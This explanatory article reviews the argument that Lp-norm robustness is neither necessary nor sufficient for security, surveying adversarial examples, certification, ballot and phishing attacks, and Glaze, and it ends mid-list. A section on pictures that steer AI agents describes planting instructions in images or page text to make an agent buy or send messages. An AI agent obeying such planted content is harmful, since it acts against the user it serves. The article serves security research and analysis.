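# The argument that Lp-norm robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for security

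## Norm robustness and the claim against it

An adversarial example is an input an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. Since about 2013, researchers have written thousands of papers on such inputs, most often about image classifiers, which are programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories. The usual experiment tests whether a classifier still answers correctly when someone alters a picture by less than a set distance, nearly always measured using a family of formulas called Lp norms. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that success in this experiment is weak evidence of security, because robustness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping attackers out.

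### Norms, balls and robust error

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) presented the best-known adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They shifted every pixel value in a photograph up or down by 0.007, roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The change was invisible to the eye, but GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classified the original as "panda" and the altered version as "gibbon" (described in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

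For each number in the image, Goodfellow and his co-authors computed the direction in which a small change would increase the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) and moved the number that way. They named this the fast gradient sign method. To explain why such small shifts are enough, they started with a single unit of a network, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. With n inputs and weights of average size m, shifting every input by ε in its worst direction changes the total by ε·m·n. This change grows with the number of inputs, which is large for a photograph, even though no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size does far less damage because its increases and decreases mostly cancel.

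To compare such changes one needs a measure of size. Write δ for the list of changes to the d numbers that make up an image. Its Lp norm is

‖δ‖p = (|δ1|^p + |δ2|^p + … + |δd|^p)^(1/p)

The L1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels, and the L2 norm is its ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest single change dominates, so the L∞ norm is the size of that change. L0 counts how many pixels differ and, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018) notes, is technically not a norm. The choice of p can change which of two perturbations counts as larger. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that an L2 length of 1.0 allows a change of one pixel by the full 255 steps of brightness, or of 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. On a scale from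 0 to 1, the one-pixel change has the maximum L∞ size of 1, while the 1,000-pixel change has an L∞ size of about 0.03. In L0, the one-pixel change is smaller by a factor of a thousand.

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a chosen Lp distance ε of a given input, and ε is the attacker's budget. A model is norm robust at an input if its answer stays correct everywhere in the ball around it. Many authors build the ball into the definition of an adversarial example. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, does so but cautions that the ball is a threat model (a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do) and not a full theory of what looks similar to people. Gilmer and his co-authors use the wider definition given at the start, which also covers inputs that were not made by slightly changing another input.

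Inside the ball, the attacker has an optimisation problem. Given an image x with true label y, the task is to

maximise L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖p ≤ ε

where L is the loss. The fast gradient sign method attempts this in one step. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and pulls the image back to the ball whenever a step has carried it outside. Once an attack has produced a δ for each test image, papers report the robust error, which is the share of test images for which f(x + δ) ≠ y, with f(x + δ) the model's answer to the altered image. Robust accuracy is the remainder, and clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the model gets right.

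Robust error is an average over randomly drawn test images, so a model can have a low robust error and still always fail on a particular image that an attacker cares about. The measured error also depends on the attack used. An attack that searches badly makes a weak model look strong, and finding the true worst change is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that proved less robust than reported when later tested with better attacks. Researchers now usually measure robust error with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks run together.

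### Adversarial training, certification and smoothing

The most successful practical defence is adversarial training, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They choose the network's weights to minimise the average loss under the worst change to each image within the ball. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. On MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits, their network reached 98.8% clean accuracy and 89.3% against the strongest attack with full access to its internals, at an L∞ budget of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, which holds thumbnail photographs in ten categories, it reached 87.3% and 45.8% at a budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker shift each value by up to 8 steps out of 255. According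 to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench now has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at the same budget, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack.

Certified robustness aims to guarantee that a model survives every possible attack within a budget, not just every known one. A certifier takes a model, an input and a budget, and either proves that no change within the budget alters the model's answer or declines to certify. One common technique, interval bound propagation, tracks the range of values each pixel could take through the network layer by layer and checks whether any other category could score highest. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls a certifier sound if it never issues a false proof and complete if it never declines when the model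 is robust. Complete certification of deep networks is NP-complete, so certifiers for large networks sometimes decline even when the model is robust. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model gets right with a proof, is therefore a lower bound on its true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

A certificate proves only that a classifier's answer stays the same, so a classifier that gave one answer to every input would be certified everywhere. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that an input an attacker has already altered can also be certified, with the wrong answer. They add that a certificate covers only the norm in which it was computed and is unlikely to cover a rotation.

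Randomized smoothing is the certification method that first scaled to ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs. It works with any classifier. Add random Gaussian noise of spread σ to the image, record the classifier's answer, do this many times over, and return the most frequent answer. If the top answer comes up with probability pA and the runner-up with probability pB, then no change of L2 length below

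R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed answer, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With two categories and σ = 0.5, a top answer that comes up 90% of the time gives a radius of 0.64, and one that comes up 99% of the time gives 1.16. The intuition is that the large random noise drowns out the small deliberate change. Since one can only estimate the probabilities by sampling, the guarantee holds with very high probability and not with certainty.

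Cohen and colleagues proved this formula and showed that it cannot be improved without knowing more about the underlying classifier, so the region that smoothing is guaranteed to protect is exactly an L2 ball. In 2019 their ImageNet models had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. The protection this provides depends on the attacker's norm. Dividing an L2 radius by the square root of d gives an L∞ radius that is certain to fit inside it. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so an L2 radius of 0.5 guarantees safety only against L∞ changes of up to about a third of one brightness step. A smoothed model may withstand larger changes, but the certificate does not establish that.

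### What the critics claimed

Justin Gilmer, Ryan Adams, Ian Goodfellow, David Andersen and George Dahl released their paper in July 2018. Adams was at Princeton and the others were at Google Brain, where Goodfellow had earlier led the work on the panda. They criticise papers that try to reduce a model's errors under the worst change within some restricted set and that give security as the reason. They call these papers the perturbation defense literature. They exempt studies of small changes that have other motives, such as better generalisation or imitation of biological vision. They also exempt the older security research on spam, malware and network intrusion, including a paper on spam filtering that used an L0 limit but gave a realistic reason for it. That still leaves, by their count, well over fifty papers that followed what they call the standard rules, under which the attacker receives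 a random test input and may change it by at most ε in some Lp norm.

The phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient" is a fair summary of the paper, although it does not appear there. The paper's closest statement is that, without certainty about what attackers can do, "increasing robustness has no clear relationship to security". The phrase also usefully splits the position into two claims that one can test separately.

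Norm robustness would be sufficient for security if attackers had no way to succeed against a model that is correct throughout the ball. This depends on the action space, the set of inputs that an attacker is able and willing to submit, of which Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five kinds. If every input in the action space lies inside the ball around some ordinary input, the attacker cannot make a norm-robust model err. But if some usable input lies outside these balls, norm robustness does not guarantee that the model handles it correctly, so robustness does not imply security. For example, someone who streams a pirated boxing match can crop the picture heavily and still please the viewers, and heavy cropping moves an image far outside any ball of the usual size.

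Norm robustness would be necessary for security only if a model that is correct throughout the ball were the only thing that could stop attackers. But other things can stop them, such as a person who checks the result, a ban after the first failed attempt, or the attacker's inability to set individual pixel values. Mangal and colleagues, who defend norm-based research, summarize the objection that the imagined attacker is both too weak, being held to limits that real attackers ignore, and too strong, having complete control over the model's input. The first flaw makes passing the test poor proof of safety, and the second makes failing it poor proof of danger.

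The claims that norm robustness is sufficient for security and that it is necessary are both fairly easy to refute as universal statements, because each needs only one counterexample. Hardly anyone defends sufficiency. Mądry and colleagues came close in 2017, when they wrote of "a concrete security guarantee that would protect against any adversary", but their formal guarantee covers only a set of changes chosen in advance, and they left richer notions of similarity to future work. Necessity has serious defenders. Mangal and his co-authors call resistance to norm-bounded attack a minimal requirement for the safe use of models where security is critical. A good argument for this view is that an attacker who is free to make large changes is usually free to make small ones too, and can therefore exploit a model that fails within the norm bound. To answer this argument, critics need cases where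 another part of the system blocks the attack or where the attacker cannot make small, precise changes; showing that attackers have wider options is not enough. Such cases would have to be common for the point to matter much in practice.

The critics also claim that norm-based work misdirects security research by drawing effort into what they call "abstract, toy games". This does not follow from norm robustness being neither necessary nor sufficient for security. A seat belt is neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, but few people would call seat belt research a mistake. Showing misdirection requires looking at what the research has produced and what other work it has displaced. The paper is also milder on this point than its reputation might suggest. The critics ask researchers either to study a realistic attacker or to give a different reason for studying small changes,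 and they leave open that a real case for the standard rules may yet turn up. Goodfellow, who had intended the norm ball in his own 2014 paper as a toy problem, adds in a footnote that research on small changes can be useful basic science with later consequences for security.

### A similar phrase about perception

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) use almost the same words about a different question. They conclude that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike to people. To show that it isn't necessary, they cite images that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. A dog in such an image still looks like the same dog, although at least 3,010 of the 3,072 numbers in the image have changed.

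To argue against sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies in which 399 participants named what each image showed. Participants named unaltered MNIST digits correctly 95% of the time, but only 3% of the time after one of the researchers had edited the digits by hand, changing about 4.5% of the pixels on average. On CIFAR-10 thumbnails, accuracy fell from 91% to 36% under changes with an L∞ size of 0.1, and from 93% to 57% under changes with an L2 length of 6. These sizes are roughly three and twelve times the limits that RobustBench uses for the same images, so the thumbnail results need some care. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that smaller changes might not mislead people at all.

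Their finding matters for security only where an attacker needs the altered input to pass for the original. Gilmer and colleagues agree that Lp distance is a poor stand-in for human vision, but they write that the standard rules would lack a strong security motivation even if the norms matched perception perfectly, because they had found no real system whose attackers needed a change that nobody could notice.

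## What attackers are free to change

A norm ball limits how much a hypothetical attacker can change an input. To find out what limits real attackers face, Gilmer and colleagues sorted possible attacks into five action spaces, based on who chooses the starting input and what the alteration must preserve.

| Action space | Who chooses the starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
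|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Not the attacker, who receives a given input | The exact appearance, so that a person cannot tell the altered input from the original | None found in 2018 |
| Content-preserving change | Not the attacker | What the input shows, such as one particular person | Pirated sports stream |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The look of a genuine input | Disguised face at a guarded entrance |
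| Content-constrained input | The attacker | A payload, such as an advertisement or working malicious code | Image spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Stolen phone that unlocks by face |

Content-constrained attacks leave the attacker much more freedom than content-preserving ones. Someone who pirates a boxing match has to show that match, whereas a spammer can send any picture that carries the advertisement. Malware is also content-constrained, because it has to keep working even if nobody looks at it.

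The norm ball does not exactly match any of the five spaces. The closest is indistinguishable perturbation, but Lp distance is an unreliable guide to what people see, as the rotated dog showed. The paper attributes the poor fit to the weak motivation for the standard rules, not to a gap in its own list. It treats physical limits separately. An attacker who has to print, paint or wear the altered object has fewer options in any of the five spaces.

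### Accomplices, bystanders and guards

How much an attacker can change depends largely on who will see the result. Viewers of the pirated boxing match want the stream to get past the automated copyright filter, so they tolerate cropping, an enlarged background, or a recording of somebody's television screen. Pirates were already using such methods in 2018.

Suppose someone posts intimate pictures of another person to harass them, and has to get the pictures past a social media site's filter. Most people who see the pictures are neutral, in that they neither help the attacker nor look for tampering. The pictures must still clearly show the victim, but this rules out few changes. The attacker could add a garish border or scribble over the background, and the pictures would still work as harassment.

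Guards limit the disguises an attacker can use. In the paper's example, cameras scan a site for the faces of a banned group, which needs to get any one member inside. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they stop anyone who covers their face or behaves oddly. The group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise, with any make-up or prosthetics that leave a plausible face on view. The new face can differ from the old one by any amount, because nobody at the entrance has seen that member undisguised. If there are no guards, the disguise need not even be plausible.

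Small facts about a product can move an attack from one action space to another. An attacker might hide a command to a voice assistant in a television advertisement to make an unauthorised purchase. The audio has to sound innocent only if somebody is in the room and the device doesn't announce what it is about to do. For such attacks, earlier researchers had built commands that people heard as unintelligible noise and recordings that were 99% similar to a clean original. Gilmer and colleagues point out that nobody knew how much less suspicious the near-copy would seem to listeners than a short burst of noise, and that the answer must depend on the setting.

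Onlookers hardly matter in attacks that involve spam, malware or stolen phones. Spammers create images from scratch so that people can read the advertisement and filters can't, so there is no original image from which to measure a distance. They can also try again whenever the filter improves. Malware authors can submit any program that runs and delivers its payload, and sophisticated authors already encrypt the payload and randomise the code that unpacks it. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything they can build.

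The paper calls these scenarios sketches and doesn't claim to cover all the relevant facts about the systems involved. But in each one, the attacker has usable options far outside any norm ball of the usual size, so norm robustness is not sufficient for security in these settings.

### Subtle changes and cruder ones

Some papers on small perturbations describe a real threat. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed the usual examples and asked whether an attacker with the stated goal would choose a tiny change over a cruder method, including methods unrelated to machine learning.

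The most common example was a stop sign altered so slightly that people don't notice the change, but a self-driving car misclassifies it. An attacker who wants cars to crash at a junction could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign, or knock it down. Knocking it down takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and works against every classifier because it leaves no sign to classify. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs even if nobody attacks them.

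The critics' comparison shows that the subtle attack is a poor way to cause crashes in general, but an attacker could have a more specific goal. A fallen sign endangers human drivers as well, and someone will probably report it and put it back up. A sign that only automated cars misread could stay in place for weeks. An attacker who wanted to discredit one company's cars might find that worth the extra effort.

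Lp limits are harder to justify for malware. Two defence papers assumed that an attacker changes only a few of the features that a detector extracts from a program, which is an L0 limit. The critics find it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly chosen malicious program, let alone count how many of the defender's features they had altered.

In three other examples, a person gets to check the machine's answer:

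- **Face-recognition glasses.** Researchers had printed patterned spectacle frames that made a face-recognition system take the wearer for somebody else. At a checkpoint with a guard, the system might display the photograph it has matched, and the guard could compare it with the person standing there. The critics think an attacker would prefer a high-quality prosthetic disguise, which fools both. They don't weigh the cost of such a disguise against the cost of a pair of printed frames.
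- **Licence plates.** A driver might want a plate that speed cameras misread and that still looks normal to a police officer. But people can review the photographs, and anyone who receives a ticket by mistake can contest it, so a misreading mainly guarantees that a person will look. Simulated mud, a retractable cover or a spray that overexposes the photograph would defeat human reviewers too.
- **Cheques.** A cheque could be altered so that a cash machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. The bank would reverse the payment as soon as a teller looked at the image, whereas an ordinary forgery might fool the teller as well.

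These cases suggest that a near-invisible change is worth making only if two conditions hold. Someone must be in a position to stop a visible change, because otherwise the attacker could just make an obvious one. There must also be nobody who will reread the input in time after the machine has acted, because fooling only the machine gains little if a person then checks the input.

Although Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case of an attacker who needs an undetectable change, they concede that subtlety may help an attacker deny responsibility or keep using an attack for longer before anyone notices. But if the invisible version fails, the attacker can use a visible one or start from a different input, so a defence against invisible changes alone leaves the attack possible. Their failure to find an example is limited evidence that none exists, since five authors in 2018 could have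 missed one. Researchers have since studied at least three possible examples.

### Faint marks on ballots

Most American voters fill in a bubble next to a candidate's name on a paper ballot, and a scanner classifies each bubble as blank or filled. Neural networks do this well, even with the ticks, crosses and stray pen marks that voters leave. According to *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (Acharya, Barnett and colleagues, 2026), machine learning has been proposed for US elections, but election systems have not yet fully integrated it. The threat therefore concerns equipment that officials may buy in the future.

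Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, imagine an attacker who breaks into a firm that prints ballots. The attacker adds a faint pattern inside the blank bubble beside a favoured candidate, so that voters see an empty bubble and the classifier sees a filled one. What happens next depends on the voter:

- A voter who skips that contest unknowingly casts a vote for the attacker's candidate.
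- A voter who chooses the attacker's candidate covers the pattern with ink, and nothing changes.
- A voter who chooses a rival appears to have voted twice. The scanner returns the ballot, and the voter either asks for a new one or submits it anyway and loses the vote.

The attack doesn't have to work often. Suppose the attacker's candidate is two points behind in a two-candidate contest that 12% of voters skip, as in Nevada's state legislative races in 2020. If every ballot carries the pattern and the classifier misreads it one time in ten, the candidate gains 1.2 points from voters who skipped the contest. If 30% of the rival's supporters whose ballots come back submit them anyway, the rival loses a little over one point. Together these shifts change the winner, even though the classifier has a robust accuracy of 90%, which would be excellent by the standards of image research.

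Invisibility is almost a requirement for an attack on printed ballots, because a voter who sees grey smudges in one bubble can easily compare it with the clean bubbles beside it and complain. The attacker also doesn't choose the starting image, since election officials lay out the ballot. This is the closest example in the literature to the indistinguishable perturbation that the critics could not find. It departs from the standard rules only in that the attacker needs just one pattern that works. All blank bubbles on a ballot should look the same, so the attacker can print that pattern many thousands of times, and an average over random test images doesn't measure that risk.

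The attack has the same weakness as the altered cheque. A person who counts the paper ballots by hand will see a blank bubble and record no vote, and this is more certain the better the pattern is hidden. Mahmood and colleagues have their attacker aim for a margin of at least half a percentage point, because a closer result often triggers a hand recount. Many places also audit a sample of paper ballots after an election, and a well-designed audit can show that the reported winner is wrong, even if it can't show why. The attack would therefore succeed only where nobody checks the paper carefully enough.

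Printing and scanning can also weaken an attack. Mahmood and colleagues tampered with images of blank bubbles at an L∞ budget of 16/255, which they judged invisible on paper. Before printing, all six of their classifiers misread every tampered bubble. After printing and scanning, the simplest classifier still misread all of them, a vision transformer named CaiT misread 86%, two others misread 16% and 4%, and the remaining two misread none.

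The people who would look at the ballots should judge whether a norm bound describes the attacker's limit. In *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems*, Kamal, Eada and colleagues (2026) showed printed examples to six election-security experts, who chose the largest change they considered undetectable for each of six attacks on four classifiers. Their L∞ limits ranged from 4/255 to 32/255. Much of the variation came from the classifier under attack, because different networks produce different patterns, and some patterns are easier to see than others of the same size. All six experts chose 4/255 or 8/255 for CaiT, while three of them accepted 32/255 for VGG-16, a convolutional network.

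Kamal and colleagues then applied the most common answer across all four classifiers to each one. This gave CaiT an L∞ budget of 16/255, although no expert had accepted more than 8/255, and an L1 budget of 20, although no expert had gone above 4. In the 2025 experiments, which used a separately trained CaiT, the printed attack fooled the network on 86% of blank bubbles at 16/255 but on fewer than 3% at 8/255. Some of the most alarming results for CaiT may therefore involve marks that a careful voter would notice.

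The choice of norm also matters. L2 and L∞ attacks did the most damage on the computer, but after printing and scanning, an L1 attack was the most effective against three of the four classifiers. VGG-16 classified every printed L∞ example correctly but only 71% of the L1 examples, though four of the six experts had set a lower L1 limit for that network than the study used. Acharya and colleagues found something similar for attackers who can't see inside the classifier. Four of their eight models correctly read every printed example from attacks that repeatedly query the model, but each of the eight misread between 7% and 48% of the printed examples from an L1 attack prepared on a substitute network.

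Ballots are a reasonable answer to the 2018 challenge if election officials adopt ballot classifiers and audit them poorly. A norm bound can roughly describe what the attacker can do, but only after people set it separately for each norm and each model. A network hardened only against L∞ perturbations could still be vulnerable to the L1 patterns that best survive printing.

### Artists who alter their own pictures

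In the second case, the person making the small changes is a defender. Image generators can learn to imitate a living artist from further training on a few dozen of the artist's works. *Glaze* (2023) presents a tool that artists can use to make small changes to a picture before they post it. This is an attack on a model's training, whereas the five action spaces describe inputs to a finished model, but the question of how visible the change may be is the same.

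Glaze first produces a copy of the picture in a very different style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting. It then searches for a small change δ to the original picture x that makes a neural network's internal description of x + δ as close as possible to its description of the copy. A generator that trains on the altered pictures learns the wrong style. To keep the change small, the designers used LPIPS instead of an Lp norm. LPIPS uses a trained neural network to estimate how different two images look to people. The search adds a penalty whenever the LPIPS distance exceeds a budget p, which the designers set to 0.05 in their main tests.

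The artist wants to show a particular work, so the starting point is fixed, and the change must preserve the work's value to viewers. This makes it a content-preserving change with unusually demanding viewers. The change can be visible as long as the damage is acceptable. In a survey of 1,156 artists, over 92% found the alterations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that Glaze lets users choose the threshold. An artist who worries more about imitators than about blemishes can accept a more visible change.

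More visible changes don't always protect better, however. After Glaze 2.0 came out, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested its strongest setting on one cartoonist's work. The alterations were easier to see than before, but an imitator who added noise to the pictures and then ran them through an upscaling model could still copy the style almost perfectly. By February 2026, imitators didn't need even that much technique. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models could remove many kinds of protective change when given a prompt as simple as "Denoise this image".

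A single budget also suits some pictures much better than others. *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?* (2026) found that protection differed between artworks even when the changes were equally visible. Using stronger changes on pictures that were hard to protect and weaker ones on easy pictures brought more works up to a given level of protection than any single setting could at the same overall visibility. Artists can therefore decide for each picture whether to accept more visible changes in exchange for more protection, and a fixed Lp bound is a poor measure of both visibility and protection.

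### Pictures that steer AI agents

The third candidate concerns AI agents that look at web pages, documents and screenshots and then click, buy or send messages for a user. Researchers have shown in experiments that slight changes to an ordinary picture can make a model that accepts both images and text do what an attacker wants. An attacker could place such a picture in an advertisement, a product listing or an email and wait for an agent to look at it.

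This situation meets one of the conditions for a worthwhile subtle attack better than ballots do, because the agent may act within seconds and a message or payment can be hard to take back by the time anyone checks the picture. It is less clear that anyone is watching beforehand. If the agent works unattended, the attacker has no person to deceive and can use any picture. If a user follows along on the screen, or a website's moderators remove odd-looking images, the picture should look as though it belongs on the page, which makes it a non-suspicious input. The attacker picks the starting image, and nobody who sees the result has an original to compare it with.

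Attackers can also use a cruder method and write the instruction in plain words on the page or inside the picture. If the agent obeys, they have no reason to try anything subtler. Subtle alterations become attractive once developers filter out written instructions or train their models to ignore them, so their value depends on how good these other defences are.

An Lp bound describes one convenient way to make adversarial images, which is to start from a photograph and change every pixel a little. It doesn't describe what an attacker could change without raising suspicion. A busy wallpaper pattern, an abstract painting or a gaudy banner could carry much larger changes without drawing attention. A model that was robust in the norm ball around every ordinary photograph would resist slightly altered photographs, but an attacker could still try the wallpaper.

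## What recorded attacks show

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned about what attackers would want to change. Records of actual phishing, spam and fraud provide a check on that reasoning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes such a check with data from companies that run large detection systems. The idea came from a July 2022 seminar, where people from industry kept telling academics that "real attackers guess".

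The paper's title refers to gradients, which the fast gradient sign method and PGD compute to decide which way to move each pixel. Whether an attacker computes gradients is separate from how large a change the attacker makes. An attacker could use gradients to design a large, garish sticker, or could find a tiny change by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a method without gradients, in which the attacker tries random changes and keeps the best one at each step. Evidence that attackers don't compute gradients is therefore only indirect evidence that they ignore norm bounds, and the inputs they submitted are better evidence on that question.

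### Phishing pages that a detector was unsure about

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident caused by the kind of optimised input researchers study. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. A phishing page imitates a well-known site, such as a bank's, to steal visitors' passwords.

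*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same detector. It uses deep learning to compare a screenshot of each page with the sites of brands that phishers often imitate. A page passes if it exactly matches a brand's genuine site. Every other page gets a confidence score for whether it imitates a brand. The detector blocks pages with high scores, lets through pages with low scores, and queues those in between for human analysts.

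In July 2022 about 9,000 phishing pages landed in that middle band. Apruzzese and colleagues report that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. From the remainder they took a small subset to examine by hand, and the project's website offers screenshots of 100 such pages. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case, and PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System* reproduces the counts:

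| What the phisher had done | Count |
|---|---|
| Restyled the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the logo | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the pictorial logo | 13 |
| Swapped in another pictorial logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images | 10 |
| Put a pattern in the background | 8 |
| Obscured the login form | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

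The counts add up to 147, so some pages must have combined several tricks. None of them requires any knowledge of the model, and phishers have used them for decades. Most also fall far outside a norm ball of the usual size. For example, setting a company's name in another typeface turns some dark pixels light, which is close to the largest possible L∞ change.

These phishing pages are what Gilmer and colleagues call non-suspicious inputs, which have to look genuine, but that requirement is loose. Draganovic and colleagues showed pages from the company's queue to 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, while most participants easily recognised others as fake. A phisher who sends a million messages can make money even if nine in ten visitors recognise the page as fake.

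The sample has a serious gap, however, because it contains only pages the detector was unsure about. A phishing page optimised well enough for the detector to judge it harmless would have reached visitors without entering the analysts' queue. The data therefore describe partly successful attacks on one model. According to PromptRiskDB, other parts of the company's system identified the sampled pages as phishing.

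### Other records of phishing

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, avoided this gap by running detectors themselves. They collected 451,514 phishing pages that companies and internet providers had reported between July 2021 and July 2023, and used them to test seven detectors from the research literature. They then reviewed 6,000 pages that the detectors had missed. For each of the four detectors that look for a brand's logo, they sorted 1,000 misses by cause.

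About 60% of these 4,000 pages had an obvious visual difference from the brand's real page. The most common was an outdated logo, found on 458 pages, possibly because the phisher had copied an old version of the site. Other phishers had added text, combined the logo with something else, changed its colours or left it out.

The other 40% showed a logo that looked much like the real one, and any subtle attacks would be among these. Ji and colleagues examined the logos that detectors had found but failed to match. For one detector, Phishpedia, 190 of 206 such logos had a similarity score between 0.6 and the detector's threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers might be adjusting logos to stay just under such thresholds. This is possible, but the scores are weak evidence for it, because every logo a detector fails to match scores below the threshold, and a slightly old or badly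 compressed logo would also fall a little short. The researchers had also retrained the detectors themselves, so the phishers can't have tuned their pages against those exact models.

A further experiment suggests why phishers might not bother with optimised changes to logos, since deleting the logos evaded detection far more often. Ji and colleagues took the login pages or home pages of 110 brands and gave them misspelt addresses, as a phisher would. Phishpedia flagged 68% of the pages. After the researchers applied small optimised changes to the logos, using five different methods, it still flagged between 53% and 62%. When they deleted the logos, it flagged only 11%. However, visitors may trust a page without a logo less, and a better optimised attack might evade detection more often than these five did.

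Some phishers avoid the classifier altogether. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) studied ten months of phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies and that the recipients then reported. Boulila and colleagues had to build a crawler that could overcome cloaking, in which a site shows a harmless page to automated visitors and the real one to people. An image classifier that visits such a site automatically never receives the phishing page. This sample has its own bias, since it contains only messages that somebody noticed.

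### Spam filters and an evasion contest

Spammers on Facebook, whose posts are content-constrained inputs, have even less opportunity to run the attacks in the research literature. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a detector with four layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The upper layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system by submitting many variations of a post. Few posts reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system's decision draws on several layers and isn't immediate, so a spammer whose post disappears may not know what led to its removal.

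The paper's third case study is a contest, which shows how skilled people choose to attack when they do get feedback. CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* gave participants ten phishing pages and seven models. They had to edit each page's source code until a model's predicted probability of phishing fell below 0.1, while keeping the page's appearance in a browser exactly the same. This invisibility requirement is as strict as any in the image literature, but it involves no norm ball, because it didn't limit how much of the code participants could change.

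A full solution required at least 70 queries to the models, and ties went to the team that used fewer. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last of the leading teams to finish, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first to finish. Both relied only on their knowledge of how web pages and phishing detectors work. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that counting queries, the usual measure of attacker effort in research, leaves out the attacker's time. They also reviewed the 88 papers on attacks against machine learning that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021, and found that only three gave a cost in dollars.

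### What attackers can see of a model

Attackers may also avoid gradients because they can't get them. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what outsiders could see of their systems or submit to them. Only 4.1% described a system open to a white-box attack, in which an outsider can access the model and submit inputs. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model wasn't required.

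Practitioners tended to allow either very few queries or any number. In 36.5% of cases, outsiders could make no queries, while about 16% of practitioners allowed fewer than 100 and another 16% set no limit. Eight of the eleven black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8% of practitioners reported a limit in that range. But an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works where the limit is higher, and roughly 24% of practitioners allowed at least that many.

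Attacks may also need more queries in practice than published results suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but finds that such attacks do worse than reported against commercial cloud services because common experimental mistakes had inflated the results.

However, the 4.1% figure probably understates how often attackers can use gradients. Almost half of the practitioners (48.1%) further trained a third-party model on their own data. If that model is public, an attacker can download it, compute gradients on the copy, and hope that the resulting input also fools the finished system. Grosse and colleagues call for more research on this kind of transfer. They also caution that respondents could report only the channels they knew about, so the real exposure may be greater.

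The survey measured the opportunity to attack these systems, so it can't show how often anyone did or what the inputs looked like. An earlier survey by Grosse found some reports of evasion in practice. The 2023 figures do show that an attacker with full knowledge of the model, which many research papers assume, would be unusual in industry.

### Network intrusion

The mismatch is even greater for systems that watch network traffic for signs of a break-in. These systems summarise each connection as a list of features, such as its duration, packet count and protocol, and a classifier labels the list harmless or malicious. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023, revised March 2026) traces the steps an attacker would have to complete.

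Most research attacks alter the list of features directly, but an outsider has no access to it. The outsider can only alter packets, and has to work out which changes to the packets would produce the desired changes in the features. This is hard for several reasons:

- The attacker usually doesn't know which features the system uses, and the system sends no verdict back to the person it is watching.
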